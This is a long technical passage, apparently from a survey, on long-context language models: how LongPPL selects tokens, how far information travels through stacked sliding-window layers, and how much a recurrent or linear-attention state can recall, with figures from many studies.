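*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same thresholds to government reports, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reference model. Only 1.42% of the tokens met them. If the loss rose by 2 nats on each of these tokens and stayed the same on the rest, LongPPL would be 7.4 times as high, but ordinary perplexity would rise by only 2.9%.

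The same dilution affects training, because models usually learn by minimising the average loss over all tokens. Few tokens depend on distant text, so predicting them better barely lowers that average. Fang and colleagues tested this by giving tokens up to five times the normal weight, depending on how much the distant text helped the model predict them. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books for 100 steps. It scored 24% on LongEval with the ordinary loss and 46% with the weighted loss. When they trained it on scientific papers instead, it scored 18% with either loss, so the benefit depends on the training text.

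### Where selected-token scores mislead

The choice of reference model can change the result of a close comparison. Mistral-7B had a better LongPPL than Qwen2-7B (2.68 against 2.96) when Qwen2-72B-Instruct was the reference, but a worse one (3.35 against 2.73) when the reference was Mistral Large 2. The correlation between LongPPL and benchmark scores was more robust. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the reference, it was −0.96, −0.89 and −0.90 on the three benchmarks. A large difference in LongPPL is therefore more trustworthy than a small one, and close comparisons are worth repeating with a second reference.

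A model should not serve as its own reference, because it selects only tokens that it predicts well, and a distant fact that it cannot retrieve never enters its score. A bounded-memory model that retrieved nothing could still score very well on the few tokens it selected. When Fang and colleagues used each of nine models as its own reference, eight scored between 1.64 and 1.75, and the ninth scored 1.92.

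Some texts also contain very few qualifying tokens. In the reports that Qiao and colleagues used, the number ranged from 6 to 7,127 per text. In their earlier study of hybrids, which fits scaling curves to LongPPL, they skipped texts with fewer than 10 selected tokens because the scores were unstable and sometimes spiked. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) used Qwen3-8B as the reference model and found no qualifying tokens in one of 50 reports and 3,920 in the other 49, about 80 per report.

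That work pools the losses from all documents before taking the exponential, which limits the effect of documents with few selected tokens. Suppose one document has 200 selected tokens with an average loss of 1 nat, and another has 2 with an average loss of 6 nats. The pooled LongPPL is exp(212/202), or 2.9. Averaging the two documents' perplexities would give 203, almost entirely because of the second document's two tokens. With either method, the number of selected tokens should appear beside the score.

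A low LongPPL can also reflect general skill at predicting text. Qiao and colleagues therefore report a companion score, ShortPPL, on tokens that the reference model predicts well, and slightly better when given only the nearby text. If two models have similar ShortPPL but very different LongPPL, they probably differ in how well they use distant text.

LongPPL has no clear advantage over ordinary perplexity on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used it with K = 64 and K = 256 to compare ways of prompting Gemma-3 4B to reason step by step. LongPPL's rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

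Choosing better tokens does not solve every problem with perplexity. Fang and colleagues attribute the mismatch between perplexity and performance on long-text tasks to averaging over unrepresentative tokens, but *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues that the formula also favours less confident models. Suppose two models must each supply ten one-token facts, always answering with their most likely token. The first gives nine of the correct answers a probability of 0.9 and the tenth 0.00001, so it gets nine right and has a perplexity of 3.5. The second gives every correct answer 0.4 and a wrong alternative 0.5, so it has a lower perplexity of 2.5 even though it gets none right.

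## Calculating how far stacked windows reach

Stacked sliding-window layers can relay information from outside the window, and *Mistral 7B* (2023) gives the usual estimate of how far. Its model has 32 layers and a 4,096-token window, so if information can move forward by up to 4,096 tokens at each layer, it can travel about 131,000 tokens by the last one. Yet the same model fails to retrieve facts from more than about 4,096 tokens back, the reach of a single layer.

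### The theoretical receptive field

Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, define the theoretical receptive field as the greatest distance that information could travel through a model. A window of W tokens includes the current one, so in one layer a token can read at most W − 1 places back. Each further layer adds the same distance. After L layers the limit is

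R_L = L(W − 1)

For Mistral 7B, R_L is 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 tokens, slightly less than the usual L × W = 131,072. Changing a token more than R_L positions back cannot affect the prediction. The formula applies only to models without full-attention layers, because a single full-attention layer extends the receptive field to the whole text.

Within that limit, a fact outside the window can reach a later token only by being copied through tokens in between. Suppose a contract gives a reference number 10,000 tokens before a question about it. In Mistral 7B, the number needs at least three hops to reach the question. Attention in one layer copies it into the vector of a token up to 4,095 places later, a higher layer copies it from there to a token further on, and a still higher layer copies it to the question. Each hop needs its own layer because a layer's only input is the output of the layer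 below.

Both intermediate tokens come before the question, so their vectors cannot depend on it. The vectors have to carry the reference number forward with no indication that it will be needed, along with the names, dates and amounts that might be needed instead. Full attention avoids this problem because the question's tokens can attend directly to the original text.

### Xiao's argument

Guangxuan Xiao, first author of the StreamingLLM work, argued in MIT HAN Lab's 2025 post *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* that information effectively travels only one or two windows, however many layers the model has. According to the post's summary, this happens because averaging dilutes the information and residual connections make it decay exponentially.

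The argument starts with a simplified model in which every token in the window gets the same attention weight, 1/W. Let P_l(d) be the share of the influence on a token's vector after l layers that comes from the token d places back. Each layer averages over the window below it, so

P_l(d) = (1/W) Σ_(j=0..W−1) P_(l−1)(d − j)

This is also the formula for a random walk. As we trace influence back from the last layer, each layer adds a step of random length between 0 and W − 1. The standard deviation of one step is about 0.29W, and the variances of independent steps add up, so after L layers the standard deviation is about 0.29W√L. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of the total distance approaches a bell curve as L increases. Xiao took twice the standard deviation, 0.58W√L, as the effective range, which grows much more slowly than LW.

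The second step of the argument adds the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output so that each token keeps much of its earlier content. Xiao modelled this as a weighted average:

h_t^(l) = a h_t^(l−1) + (1 − a) × (average of h^(l−1) over the window)

The strength a is a simplification, since real transformers add the two parts without such weights and then normalise. *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument for models that run the same layers repeatedly, and gives 0.9 to 0.99 as typical values for a.

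Information from d tokens back needs at least about d/W hops, and each hop multiplies its strength by 1 − a. This suggests a bound of

P_L(d) ≤ C (1 − a)^(d/W)

where C is a constant. Taking 1% as the cut-off and solving for the distance gives

effective range ≈ W × ln(100) / ln(1/(1 − a))

or 2W for a = 0.9 and 1.5W for a = 0.95. The number of layers does not appear in the formula.

Some summaries of the post contain errors in their formulas or figures. *what i've been reading* (2025) omits a minus sign, so its formula gives a negative range. It also says that 10 layers with 1,000-token windows have a theoretical reach of 100,000 tokens, which would take 100 layers. It estimates that 10^−130 of the influence survives those 100 hops. That is right for a = 0.95, but the example just before it uses a = 0.9, which would give 10^−100. *Stacking SWA Notes* puts the spread for 100 layers of 100-token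 windows at about 1,000 tokens, but the formula gives a standard deviation of 290.

### Adding layers does extend the reach

The conclusion that depth does not help is wrong even within Xiao's own model, with or without the residual connection.

Without it, 0.29W√L measures how widely the influence spreads around its average distance, which also grows with depth. A language model can't attend to later tokens, so each layer adds (W − 1)/2 to the distance on average, and the mean after L layers is L(W − 1)/2. For Mistral 7B's dimensions, the influence would be centred about 65,500 tokens back, with a standard deviation of about 6,700. *LT2* includes this mean in its formula for the bell curve but still concludes that the effective range grows only with √L.

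The square-root rule comes from image models. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), which cites Xiao, draws a parallel with convolutional networks, where the effective receptive field covers only a small part of the theoretical one. *SoLA-Vision* (2026) makes the argument for an image model and states the required assumption that the average step is zero. The assumption holds when a window extends equally in both directions, because steps to the left and right cancel out, but not when every step goes backward.

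The version with residual connections is more useful because a model without them is unrealistic. With 32 layers, a model without residual connections would use almost no information from the most recent window, since 32 random steps rarely add up to less than one window.

In that version, each layer either leaves the influence where it is, with weight a, or moves it back by a random step, with weight 1 − a. The number of moves K over L layers therefore has a binomial distribution:

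P(K = k) = [L! / (k!(L − k)!)] (1 − a)^k a^(L−k)

Its mean is L(1 − a). Multiplying by the average length of a step gives

mean reach = L(1 − a)(W − 1)/2 ≈ L(1 − a)W/2

For L = 32 and a = 0.9, an average of 3.2 moves gives a mean reach of 1.6W, or about 6,550 tokens when W = 4,096. Doubling the number of layers doubles this mean reach.

Xiao's bound doesn't account for this because it includes the factor for each hop but not the number of ways to arrange the hops. Three hops contribute a factor of 0.1³ = 0.001, the other 29 layers contribute 0.9^29, or 0.047, and there are 4,960 ways to choose which 3 of the 32 layers make the hops. The product is 0.23, so almost a quarter of the influence arrives in exactly three hops. The "constant" C has to grow with depth to include the number of arrangements.

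The same distribution gives the share of influence that comes from beyond 2W, the supposed limit for a = 0.9:

| Layers | Theoretical receptive field | Mean reach | Influence from beyond 2W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16W | 0.8W | 6% |
| 32 | 32W | 1.6W | 31% |
| 64 | 64W | 3.2W | 80% |

With 32 layers, a token two windows back has slightly more influence than a token half a window back. For a = 0.95, about 17% of the influence comes from tokens beyond the supposed limit of 1.5W.

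Xiao was right that the effective range falls far short of the theoretical one. With 32 layers and a = 0.9, 99% of the influence comes from the last 4.3 windows, or about 17,800 tokens. Tokens more than 10W (40,960 tokens) back contribute about 5 billionths of the influence, even though 10W is less than a third of the theoretical receptive field. Information from the far end of that field has only one path, which requires a hop at every layer, and its influence decays as severely as Xiao calculated.

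These figures depend heavily on a. At a = 0.99, the top of the range that Deng and colleagues give, the mean reach of 32 layers falls to 0.16W.

### What averaging leaves out

In the averaging model, a 32-layer network with a = 0.9 gets 69% of its influence from outside the window, but Mistral 7B retrieves nothing from there. An average over thousands of tokens can preserve the topic or style of the earlier text, but it loses the digits of a reference number by mixing them with the surrounding tokens. So a large influence in this model does not mean that a fact can be retrieved.

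Assuming that attention is spread evenly across the window can underestimate how far information travels. Trained attention heads are often sharp, putting most of their weight on one token instead of 1/4,096 on each. A chain of sharp heads could copy a number forward intact over several windows. Even if the copy took up only a small part of each token's vector, a later head could learn to read it.

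How much such a chain could carry depends on how many positions a token can copy from. *InfoFlow* (2026) reports that in trained two-layer transformers, a token's vector after one attention layer retains information from its own position and from the position that each head scores highest. Retrieving information from any other position takes exponentially many parameters. If the same holds in larger models, a token in Mistral 7B, which has 32 heads per layer, could copy cleanly from about 32 of the 4,096 positions in its window. Different tokens can copy different facts, so the next window as a whole can hold information from more positions. But the heads still copy this information before the question appears, so the question can't influence which facts they copy.

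The model has to learn to do this during training, and Hutchins and colleagues note that using several hops is harder to learn than reading a token directly. They compared two 12-layer models with 512-token windows, which gave both a theoretical receptive field of about 6,100 tokens. One was a Transformer-XL, an earlier design that processes text in segments and caches vectors from the previous segment. Training cannot adjust how that model computes the cached vectors to make them more useful for later text, so it gets no direct signal for the first hop of a relay. The other model used a sliding window over 4,096-token segments, which let the training signal pass back through several windows. The table below compares their losses, in bits per token, with those of a Transformer-XL with a 2,048-token window.

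| Model | Books | Mathematics papers | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, W = 512 | 3.62 | 1.45 | 1.21 |
| Sliding window, W = 512 | 3.60 | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| Transformer-XL, W = 2,048 | 3.58 | 1.31 | 1.01 |

Better training of the relay helped a little on novels, papers and code. Widening the window helped far more on papers and code, although the 512-token models could already reach well past 2,048 tokens in theory. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that citations, definitions and complicated syntax need direct attention, while novels depend more on subtle relationships that several hops can capture.

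They also give an example of a relay failing over a short distance. In *An Unsentimental Journey through Cornwall*, the word "DAY" appears in the table of contents and again in a chapter heading at token 983. The first appearance is between 512 and 983 tokens before the second, so the relay needed only two hops. A 13-layer Transformer-XL with 512-token windows, whose theoretical receptive field is over 6,600 tokens, had a loss of 11.6 on the heading. A model with an added recurrent state had a loss of 0.8. The researchers were looking for the tokens where the two models' losses differed most, so this is an extreme case.

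Short training texts also do little to teach a model a long relay. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* notes that Mistral 7B v0.1 has a listed context length of 8,192 tokens, twice its window. If its training sequences were no longer than that, none of them could have trained it to carry a fact ten windows forward.

### Measured influence

The gradient measurements by Chi and colleagues make it possible to compare the theoretical receptive field of their 12-layer sliding-window models with the effective range, which covers 99% of the influence:

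| Window | Theoretical receptive field | Effective range | Effective range in windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1,428 | 768 | 6.4 |
| 160 | 1,908 | 1,024 | 6.4 |
| 320 | 3,828 | 1,536 | 4.8 |

The measured range is 40–54% of the theoretical one and at least twice the 2.4 windows that the averaging model gives for 12 layers and a = 0.9. The measurement uses gradients and the model uses shares of an average, so the two are not quite comparable, but a gap this large suggests that a is lower than 0.9 in these models or that their heads pass information on more efficiently than uniform averaging would.

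Sun and colleagues tested a sliding-window model on books, and its perplexity stopped improving after about four windows of context, which suggests a similar distance.

### PowerAttention and a trained relay

*PowerAttention* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training could teach a model to relay a specific fact. They replaced full attention in Qwen2-7B, which has 28 layers, with a sliding window of nine 256-token blocks plus the first block of the text. After further training on 1 billion tokens of ordinary text, they fine-tuned the model on passkey retrieval, where it must find a short code hidden in filler. The training texts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

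Each layer can move information eight blocks, or 2,048 tokens, so the theoretical receptive field is about 57,000 tokens. The model retrieved passkeys well in texts of up to 12,000 tokens but did much worse at 16,000. In texts of 32,000 tokens, it failed to retrieve passkeys from the first half. Chen and colleagues estimate that the information fades to almost nothing after passing through about six layers. So even though the model was trained on this exact task, information traveled only about a fifth of the theoretical distance. A model trained with windows from the start might do better, since this one had first learned to use full attention.

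They also hid one of six words as the passkey near the start of a 16,000-token text and trained simple classifiers to identify it from the model's vectors at each layer and block. When they imposed the sliding window on the original model without further training, information about the word spread forward steadily from layer to layer, as expected from the relay. At the last block of the last layer, over six windows from the word, the classifier was right 48% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

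With 28 layers and a = 0.9, the averaging model would leave less than a ten-thousandth of the influence at that distance, so faint information can survive where the model predicts almost none. This faint information was not enough for reliable retrieval. Further training lowered the classifier's accuracy to 37%, which Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute to overfitting.

PowerAttention proposes a design that needs fewer hops than a sliding window. Each token reads a smaller local window, the first block and a few distant blocks whose distances are powers of two. Any whole number is a sum of distinct powers of two, so information can cross n blocks in at most about log₂ n hops. For example, 100 = 64 + 32 + 4, so a fact 100 blocks back is three hops away. With the sliding window it would be 13 hops away, because each hop covers at most eight blocks.

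After the same training as the sliding window, PowerAttention retrieved passkeys throughout 32,000-token texts while attending to about as many tokens per layer. The difference did not show in perplexity, which on books at 32,000 tokens was 10.00 for PowerAttention and 9.97 for the sliding window. Both perplexity curves were nearly flat from 4,000 tokens on.

PowerAttention saves computation but does not bound memory. A block that is five blocks back now will later be 8, 16 and 32 blocks back, so the software cannot discard it and must keep the whole KV cache.

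### Retrieval just outside the window

In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested whether models relay facts without special training. They limited five open models to a cache of 512 tokens, gave each a secret code followed by filler, and asked for the code after the code's keys and values had left the cache. They checked only which of four possible codes got the highest score, without requiring the models to write out the answer, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

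Just after the code became unavailable, Qwen2.5-0.5B was right in 32% of trials, Qwen2.5-3B in 47%, Llama 3.1 8B in 82%, Mistral 7B in 97% and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B in 100%. When the models restarted with only the last 512 tokens, they did no better than guessing. The successful models must therefore have used information about the code stored at later tokens.

A harder version of the test put the code 32 to 256 tokens outside the final window. The text said near the start that the code would follow a certain marker, and the marker and code came later. When fewer than 512 tokens of filler separated the instruction from the marker, Muse Glimmer averaged 95% and Mistral 54%. With 512 or more, they fell to 63% and 40%, and the other three models scored close to chance.

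Mistral and Muse Glimmer are also the two models originally designed with sliding-window layers. DeLise and Cromelin suggest that training with windows may encourage the relay, but the models differ in too many other ways to establish this. Muse Glimmer normally has full-attention layers as well, which the test limited to 512 tokens.

These results seem to conflict with Mistral's sharp limit at its normal 4,096-token window. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* also cites a study by Assogba and Ren, in which Mistral failed to retrieve a function in computer code from more than about 4,000 tokens back, and the limit moved when they changed the window. The difference in scoring may explain much of the conflict, since a faint trace can be enough to favour one of four codes but not to reproduce a number or a function. The distances also differ. The furthest code in DeLise and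 Cromelin's tests was only half a window outside the cache, so even their best results show a relay working over one or two hops, far fewer than the 32 used to calculate the theoretical receptive field.

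## Calculating how much a recurrent state can hold

Every token changes a recurrent layer's state, and some trace of the token can remain there indefinitely because there is no window edge to cut it off. But the state has a fixed size, which limits how many separate facts it can hold.

### Counting the possible states

A state of m bits can take only 2^m different values. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, used this to prove a limit on copying. In their task, a model reads a random string of L tokens, each equally likely to be any of D symbols. It then reads a marker that means "copy" and must reproduce the string exactly. If |S| is the number of possible states, the proof goes as follows:

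1. After reading the string and the marker, the model is in one of |S| states.
2. That state determines everything the model generates next. It fixes the first output token, the state and that token fix the next state, and so on.
3. Each state therefore leads to a single output string, so the model can produce at most |S| different strings.
4. There are D^L possible strings, all equally likely, so the model copies correctly with probability at most |S|/D^L.

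The error rate is therefore at least 1 − |S|/D^L. For example, there are eight binary strings of length 3, but a 2-bit state can take only four values, so a model with that state fails on at least half of the strings. Adding parameters doesn't lower this bound, because the parameters are the same for every string.

Jelassi and colleagues consider a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers, or 32,000 bits. A random token from a 50,000-word vocabulary carries log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, so the state has room for about 2,050 tokens. For 2,051 tokens, the chance of a perfect copy is at most 1 in 42,000. The chance falls abruptly because every token has to be right. A model could still reproduce 2,050 of the tokens and guess the last.

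Real models usually have much more room than this. The 8 MiB of recurrent state in the earlier 32-layer example is 67 million bits, enough to store 4.3 million random tokens. A random text of 131,072 tokens needs only about 250 KiB. So the theorem rules out perfect recall of unlimited text, but it doesn't explain why recurrent models lose facts at ordinary lengths.

### How a transformer copies

Jelassi and colleagues also designed a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. For each token of the source, the first layer builds a key from the n tokens before it and uses the token itself as the value. During copying, the query is the last n tokens written. The second layer finds the matching key and outputs its value, which is the token that came next in the source.

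The method fails only if the same n tokens occur twice in the source, which for random strings has a probability below L²/D^n. With a vocabulary size of D = 50,000 and a string length of L = 100,000 tokens, matching n = 3 tokens at a time keeps this probability below 1 in 12,500. The network's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of L. The transformer stays within the counting limit because its KV cache grows linearly with L.

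Trained transformers seem to copy in a similar way. Repeating a sequence of up to four tokens in the source left their accuracy about the same, but repeating a longer one lowered it.

### Learning to copy

Jelassi and colleagues tested how easily models learn the task by training transformers and Mamba models (Mamba is the predecessor of Mamba-2) with about 160 million parameters on random strings of letters. The transformers needed about 10 times fewer examples than Mamba on strings of up to 30 letters, and about 100 times fewer on strings of up to 300.

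The researchers then trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens until they made no errors, and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the transformers declined much more gradually. One transformer was still almost perfect at 1,000 tokens. It limited some attention heads to the nearest few tokens and gave the others no position information.

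Mamba's state was large enough to hold the string in this test. A random string of 1,000 letters carries about 4,700 bits, which would fit in 147 32-bit numbers. The model had 24 layers with at least 1,024 × 32 state numbers each, more than 780,000 in total. It apparently failed because it had learned a way of copying that worked only at the lengths it was trained on.

The same work compares pretrained models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity on the Pile than Pythia transformers of the same size. Each model was also given a phone book of random names and numbers and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model did better than the largest Mamba model. Yet 70 ten-digit numbers carry only about 2,300 bits, so the state had ample room for them.

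Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, found a similar mismatch in models with 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens. A transformer had a perplexity of 7.26 and Mamba 7.48, but on FDA, a benchmark for extracting facts from documents, the transformer scored 73.2% and Mamba 12.9%.

### Interference between stored pairs

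Counting bits gives the capacity of an ideal code, in which every possible state stands for a different text. Linear attention uses its state much less efficiently, because the associations it stores interfere with each other. If the state holds n pairs with unit-length keys, reading it with key k_j gives

S k_j = v_j + Σ_(i≠j) (k_i·k_j) v_i

The first term is the right answer and the sum is interference. For random keys in d dimensions, the dot product k_i·k_j averages zero and its square averages 1/d. If the values are also random and equally long, the n − 1 unwanted terms add up in power, so

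noise power / signal power ≈ (n − 1)/d

When a state stores more than d pairs, some interference is unavoidable even with ideally chosen keys, as *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) points out. *Direct access attention* (2026) traces this limit to 1972 work on matrix memories, and *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) identified it in linear attention.

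A model can tolerate some noise because it only has to choose the right token. It compares the result of the reading with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, and random noise is unlikely to point strongly towards any particular wrong one. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, calculated the chance of success for a simplified Mamba layer, which is linear attention preceded by a short convolution. With keys of N numbers, values of D numbers and a vocabulary of V tokens, the probability of retrieving the right token is

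p ≈ Φ( √(ND/(n + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first square root measures how far the right token's score stands above the noise, in standard deviations. The second estimates the highest score that any of the V tokens would reach by chance.

For a 128 × 128 state and a 50,000-word vocabulary, the two formulas give:

| Stored pairs | Noise power / signal power | Chance of retrieving the right token |
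|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | over 99.9% |
| 128 | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 7.99 | 19% |

With 128 pairs, the noise is as strong as the signal, but retrieval still almost always succeeds. The chance of success falls to 50% at about 630 pairs. Based on the number of bits alone, the same state stored as 16-bit numbers could hold 16,800 random tokens, about 27 times as many.

Koren and colleagues found that trained versions of the simplified layer followed their formula closely. A full Mamba layer followed a curve of the same shape but could hold roughly twice as many pairs at the same accuracy.

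### What decay and the delta rule change

Decay limits the noise by weakening old pairs. Suppose the layer multiplies the state by α = 0.99 before storing each pair. The total noise power is then at most 1/(d(1 − α²)) times the signal power of a newly stored pair, however long the text. For d = 128, this limit is less than 0.4. But a pair stored 100 pairs ago has lost 87% of its signal power, so its noise-to-signal ratio is 2.9. For a pair stored 500 pairs ago, the ratio is about 9,000. Without decay, the ratio after storing 1,024 pairs would be about 8 for every pair, regardless of age.

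Researchers call Gated DeltaNet's erase-and-write step the delta rule, and its predecessor, DeltaNet, uses it without decay. In the earlier example of two keys whose dot product is 0.6, the delta rule with β = 1 subtracts the 0.6 v_1 that the state returns for k_2 before it writes v_2, so reading with k_2 returns exactly v_2. The subtraction also weakens the older pair, because reading with k_1 now returns 0.64 v_1 + 0.6 v_2 instead of v_1 + 0.6 v_2.

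This happens because the update corrects only the current pair. *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) describes it as a gradient step on the error

½ ‖v_t − S k_t‖²

which contains no term for earlier pairs. With random keys and β = 1, each write removes on average 1/d of every older association. When d = 128, an association keeps 37% of its strength after 128 further writes and 0.03% after 1,024. A smaller β erases less.

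The delta rule helps most when keys recur. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes that the rule writes only the difference between the new value and the stored one. If a text repeats a fact that the state already returns correctly, the state doesn't change, whereas plain linear attention adds a second copy. But as *Direct access attention* puts it, the gain is "interference removed rather than slots added", and capacity still grows only in proportion to the size of the keys.

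### How recall grows with state size

Researchers usually measure capacity with multi-query associative recall, which Arora and colleagues introduced in *Zoology*. The model reads many random key-value pairs and must then give the values for several of the keys. Earlier tests used a small vocabulary and required one value at a fixed position, and gated convolutions could pass them even though they recall poorly on real text.

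In 2024 work on linear attention, Arora and colleagues varied the state size of several designs. Within each design, a larger state almost always improved recall, but recall still differed between designs with equally large states. Of the earlier recurrent and convolutional designs, Mamba had the best recall for its state size, and H3 and Hyena did much worse.

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured the relationship more precisely. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, plain linear attention and DeltaNet retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. With 32,768 tokens, plain linear attention needed about 36 numbers per pair, close to the increase that Koren and colleagues' formula predicts. Increasing the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million made little difference if the state stayed the same size. Each number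 in the state stored less than 0.4 bits, counting only the values in the pairs.

From this ratio, they predicted that a single layer the size of those in their language models could retrieve about 3,600 pairs. They trained such layers on this task alone and tested them with 4,096 pairs in a 16,000-token text. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 pairs and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018. The state had about 130,000 numbers, as many as one layer's cache holds for 64 tokens in the earlier worked example. A recurrent state can therefore store random pairs in far less space than a cache.

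Lindqvist and Orvieto found nearly the same scaling for copying random tokens, at about one token per 30 numbers. Results varied more among larger layers. With states of the same size, plain linear attention copied 91% of 4,096 random tokens correctly and DeltaNet 90%, but Kimi Delta Attention only 49%. Kimi Delta Attention sets a separate decay rate for each channel, and many channels had not learned to keep their contents. In the smaller models, designs with the delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, as expected, since the delta rule weakens older pairs. Plain linear attention did slightly better on the first 16.

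Plain linear attention did much worse in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026). Its accuracy with 16 or 24 pairs stayed low at every state size tested, while a gated version improved steadily as its state grew. Differences in the surrounding layers could explain such conflicting results. The key and the value are separate tokens, so a layer has to combine neighbouring tokens before it can store them as a pair. A short convolution does this. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026), adding a short convolution raised recall accuracy by about 50 percentage points with no change in state size. The simplified Mamba of Koren and colleagues failed completely without its convolution.

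Koren and colleagues also found that stacking layers increases capacity as if their states were combined. The 8 MiB state has 4.2 million numbers, so at 36 numbers per pair it could hold about 117,000 pairs. This estimate is optimistic because the layers of a language model do more than store pairs, and ordinary training leaves much of the capacity unused.

### Why it matters when the question arrives

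If the question comes after the text, a recurrent state, like a relay between windows, has to hold the answer to every question that might follow. Suppose a phone book has 1,000 entries with random ten-digit numbers. A model that reads the phone book before it gets the name to look up must store all 1,000 numbers, or about 33,000 bits. A model that already has the name only needs to store that name and one number, which takes about 33 bits for the number.

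Jelassi and colleagues gave models a random string and a short sequence from it, and asked for the tokens that followed the sequence in the string. When the sequence came after the string, Mamba and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, did poorly on strings longer than the 30 tokens they had trained on. When the sequence came before the string, both still answered perfectly on longer strings and did better than some of the transformers.

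### The Impossibility Triangle

Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, extends the counting argument to models that may make some mistakes. The work defines three properties of a model reading a text of T tokens:

- **Efficiency:** the computation for each token does not grow with T.
- **Compactness:** the number of bits in the state does not grow with T.
- **Recall:** the number of key-value pairs that the model can retrieve at a given accuracy grows in proportion to T.

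The theorem states that no model can have all three. If the state has q bits and the model may answer wrongly with probability ε, the number of pairs it can retrieve is at most

n = q / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1)

The state can carry at most q bits about the values, and the proof compares this limit with the number of bits needed to retrieve them. Retrieving one random value with error rate ε takes at least (1 − ε) log₂ V − 1 bits. Because the values are independent, the bits needed for each one add up.

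The proof doesn't rely on efficiency. A compact model can't achieve this kind of recall however much computation it spends on each token, so the conflict is only between compactness and recall. Zhou describes a model with both, but it rereads the whole text from external storage for each question. Zhou's own definition rules this out, because it allows a model to answer only from its state.

Two propositions apply the result to hybrids. A hybrid with at least one full-attention layer can achieve recall, but it is neither compact nor efficient. If a hybrid's only attention layers use a sliding window of w tokens, it can retrieve at most w pairs plus the limit for its recurrent state. This maximum does not grow with the length of the text.

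The second proposition assumes that the window layers hold nothing about tokens that have left the window. But DeLise and Cromelin showed that later tokens can carry information about those tokens forward. A window layer's cache also has far more bits than it needs to store w tokens. Counting those bits would raise the limit, but it still wouldn't grow with the length of the text.

Zhou's experiments are too small to test how tight the bound is. Their sequences had at most 64 tokens, which fit no more than 20 pairs, while the theorem allows up to 18,724 pairs for a state of 65,536 bits, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and 90% accuracy. The results do show how well small models learned the task. In sequences of 32 tokens, which fit up to 10 pairs, a four-layer Mamba model retrieved only one pair. Replacing one Mamba layer with full attention raised this to 7, and replacing two raised it to 10.

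The theorem assumes that the pairs are random and independent, that the question comes after the text, and that the model cannot reread the text. Real documents often violate the first assumption because much of their content is predictable.

### Larger states and compressible text

One response to these limits is to make the state larger. At 36 numbers per pair, the state would need about 19 million numbers, or 36 MiB, to hold a text of 1,048,576 tokens made up entirely of random pairs. This is far less than the 128 GiB cache of the full-attention model in the earlier example. However, the estimate extrapolates the measured scaling well beyond the 4,096 pairs in the largest test and assumes that the model uses its whole state for recall. A larger state would also require more computation per token, and any fixed size would still be too small for a long enough text of this kind.

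Ordinary text takes fewer bits to store than random tokens. A model with a perplexity of 9 could compress text to log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits per token, compared with 15.6 bits for a random token from a 50,000-word vocabulary. In principle, the 32,000-bit state in Jelassi and colleagues' example could hold about 10,000 tokens of such text, compared with 2,050 random tokens.

Their tests on pretrained models show that this matters in practice. They gave each model two copies of a passage of web text and asked for a third. Even the smallest Pythia model did much better than the largest Mamba model. Shuffling the words hurt Mamba more than Pythia, and the largest Mamba model scored zero on shuffled passages of 300 tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto also found that layers trained to copy were more accurate on ordinary text than on random tokens.

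Compression helps much less with the details that people often look up. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits to store, however predictable the rest of the document is. A model can retain the gist of a contract and still lose its reference number.

But a text with only a few such details needs little memory, however long it is, so capacity can't explain every failure. Boesch and Wee tested small recurrent models that could recall 32 pairs. When the models had to retrieve 4 pairs from among distracting tokens, their accuracy fell to chance at every length tested. Boesch and Wee then gradually increased the distance between the pairs and the questions during training, and accuracy rose from 2.1% to 100% with the same architecture and state size.

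## Checking whether a trained model uses its recurrent state at length

Recurrent models often lose facts that their states have ample room for. To answer a question about a fact, a trained model has to write the fact into its state, keep it there while processing later text, and retrieve it when the question arrives. Ordinary training may not teach the model to do all three.

Lindqvist and Orvieto tested how well language models copy text before and after training on copying. They first trained models with about 340 million parameters on 4,096-token sequences of web text. They then gave each model a passage twice in a row and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token of the second copy. With a 2,048-token passage, a full-attention model was right 95.4% of the time and DeltaNet 56%. With a 4,096-token passage, DeltaNet scored about 50%, roughly what it scored without having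 read the passage first. The full-attention model fell to 33% because the second copy lay beyond its training length. After further training on copying, DeltaNet scored 99.8% with a state of the same size.

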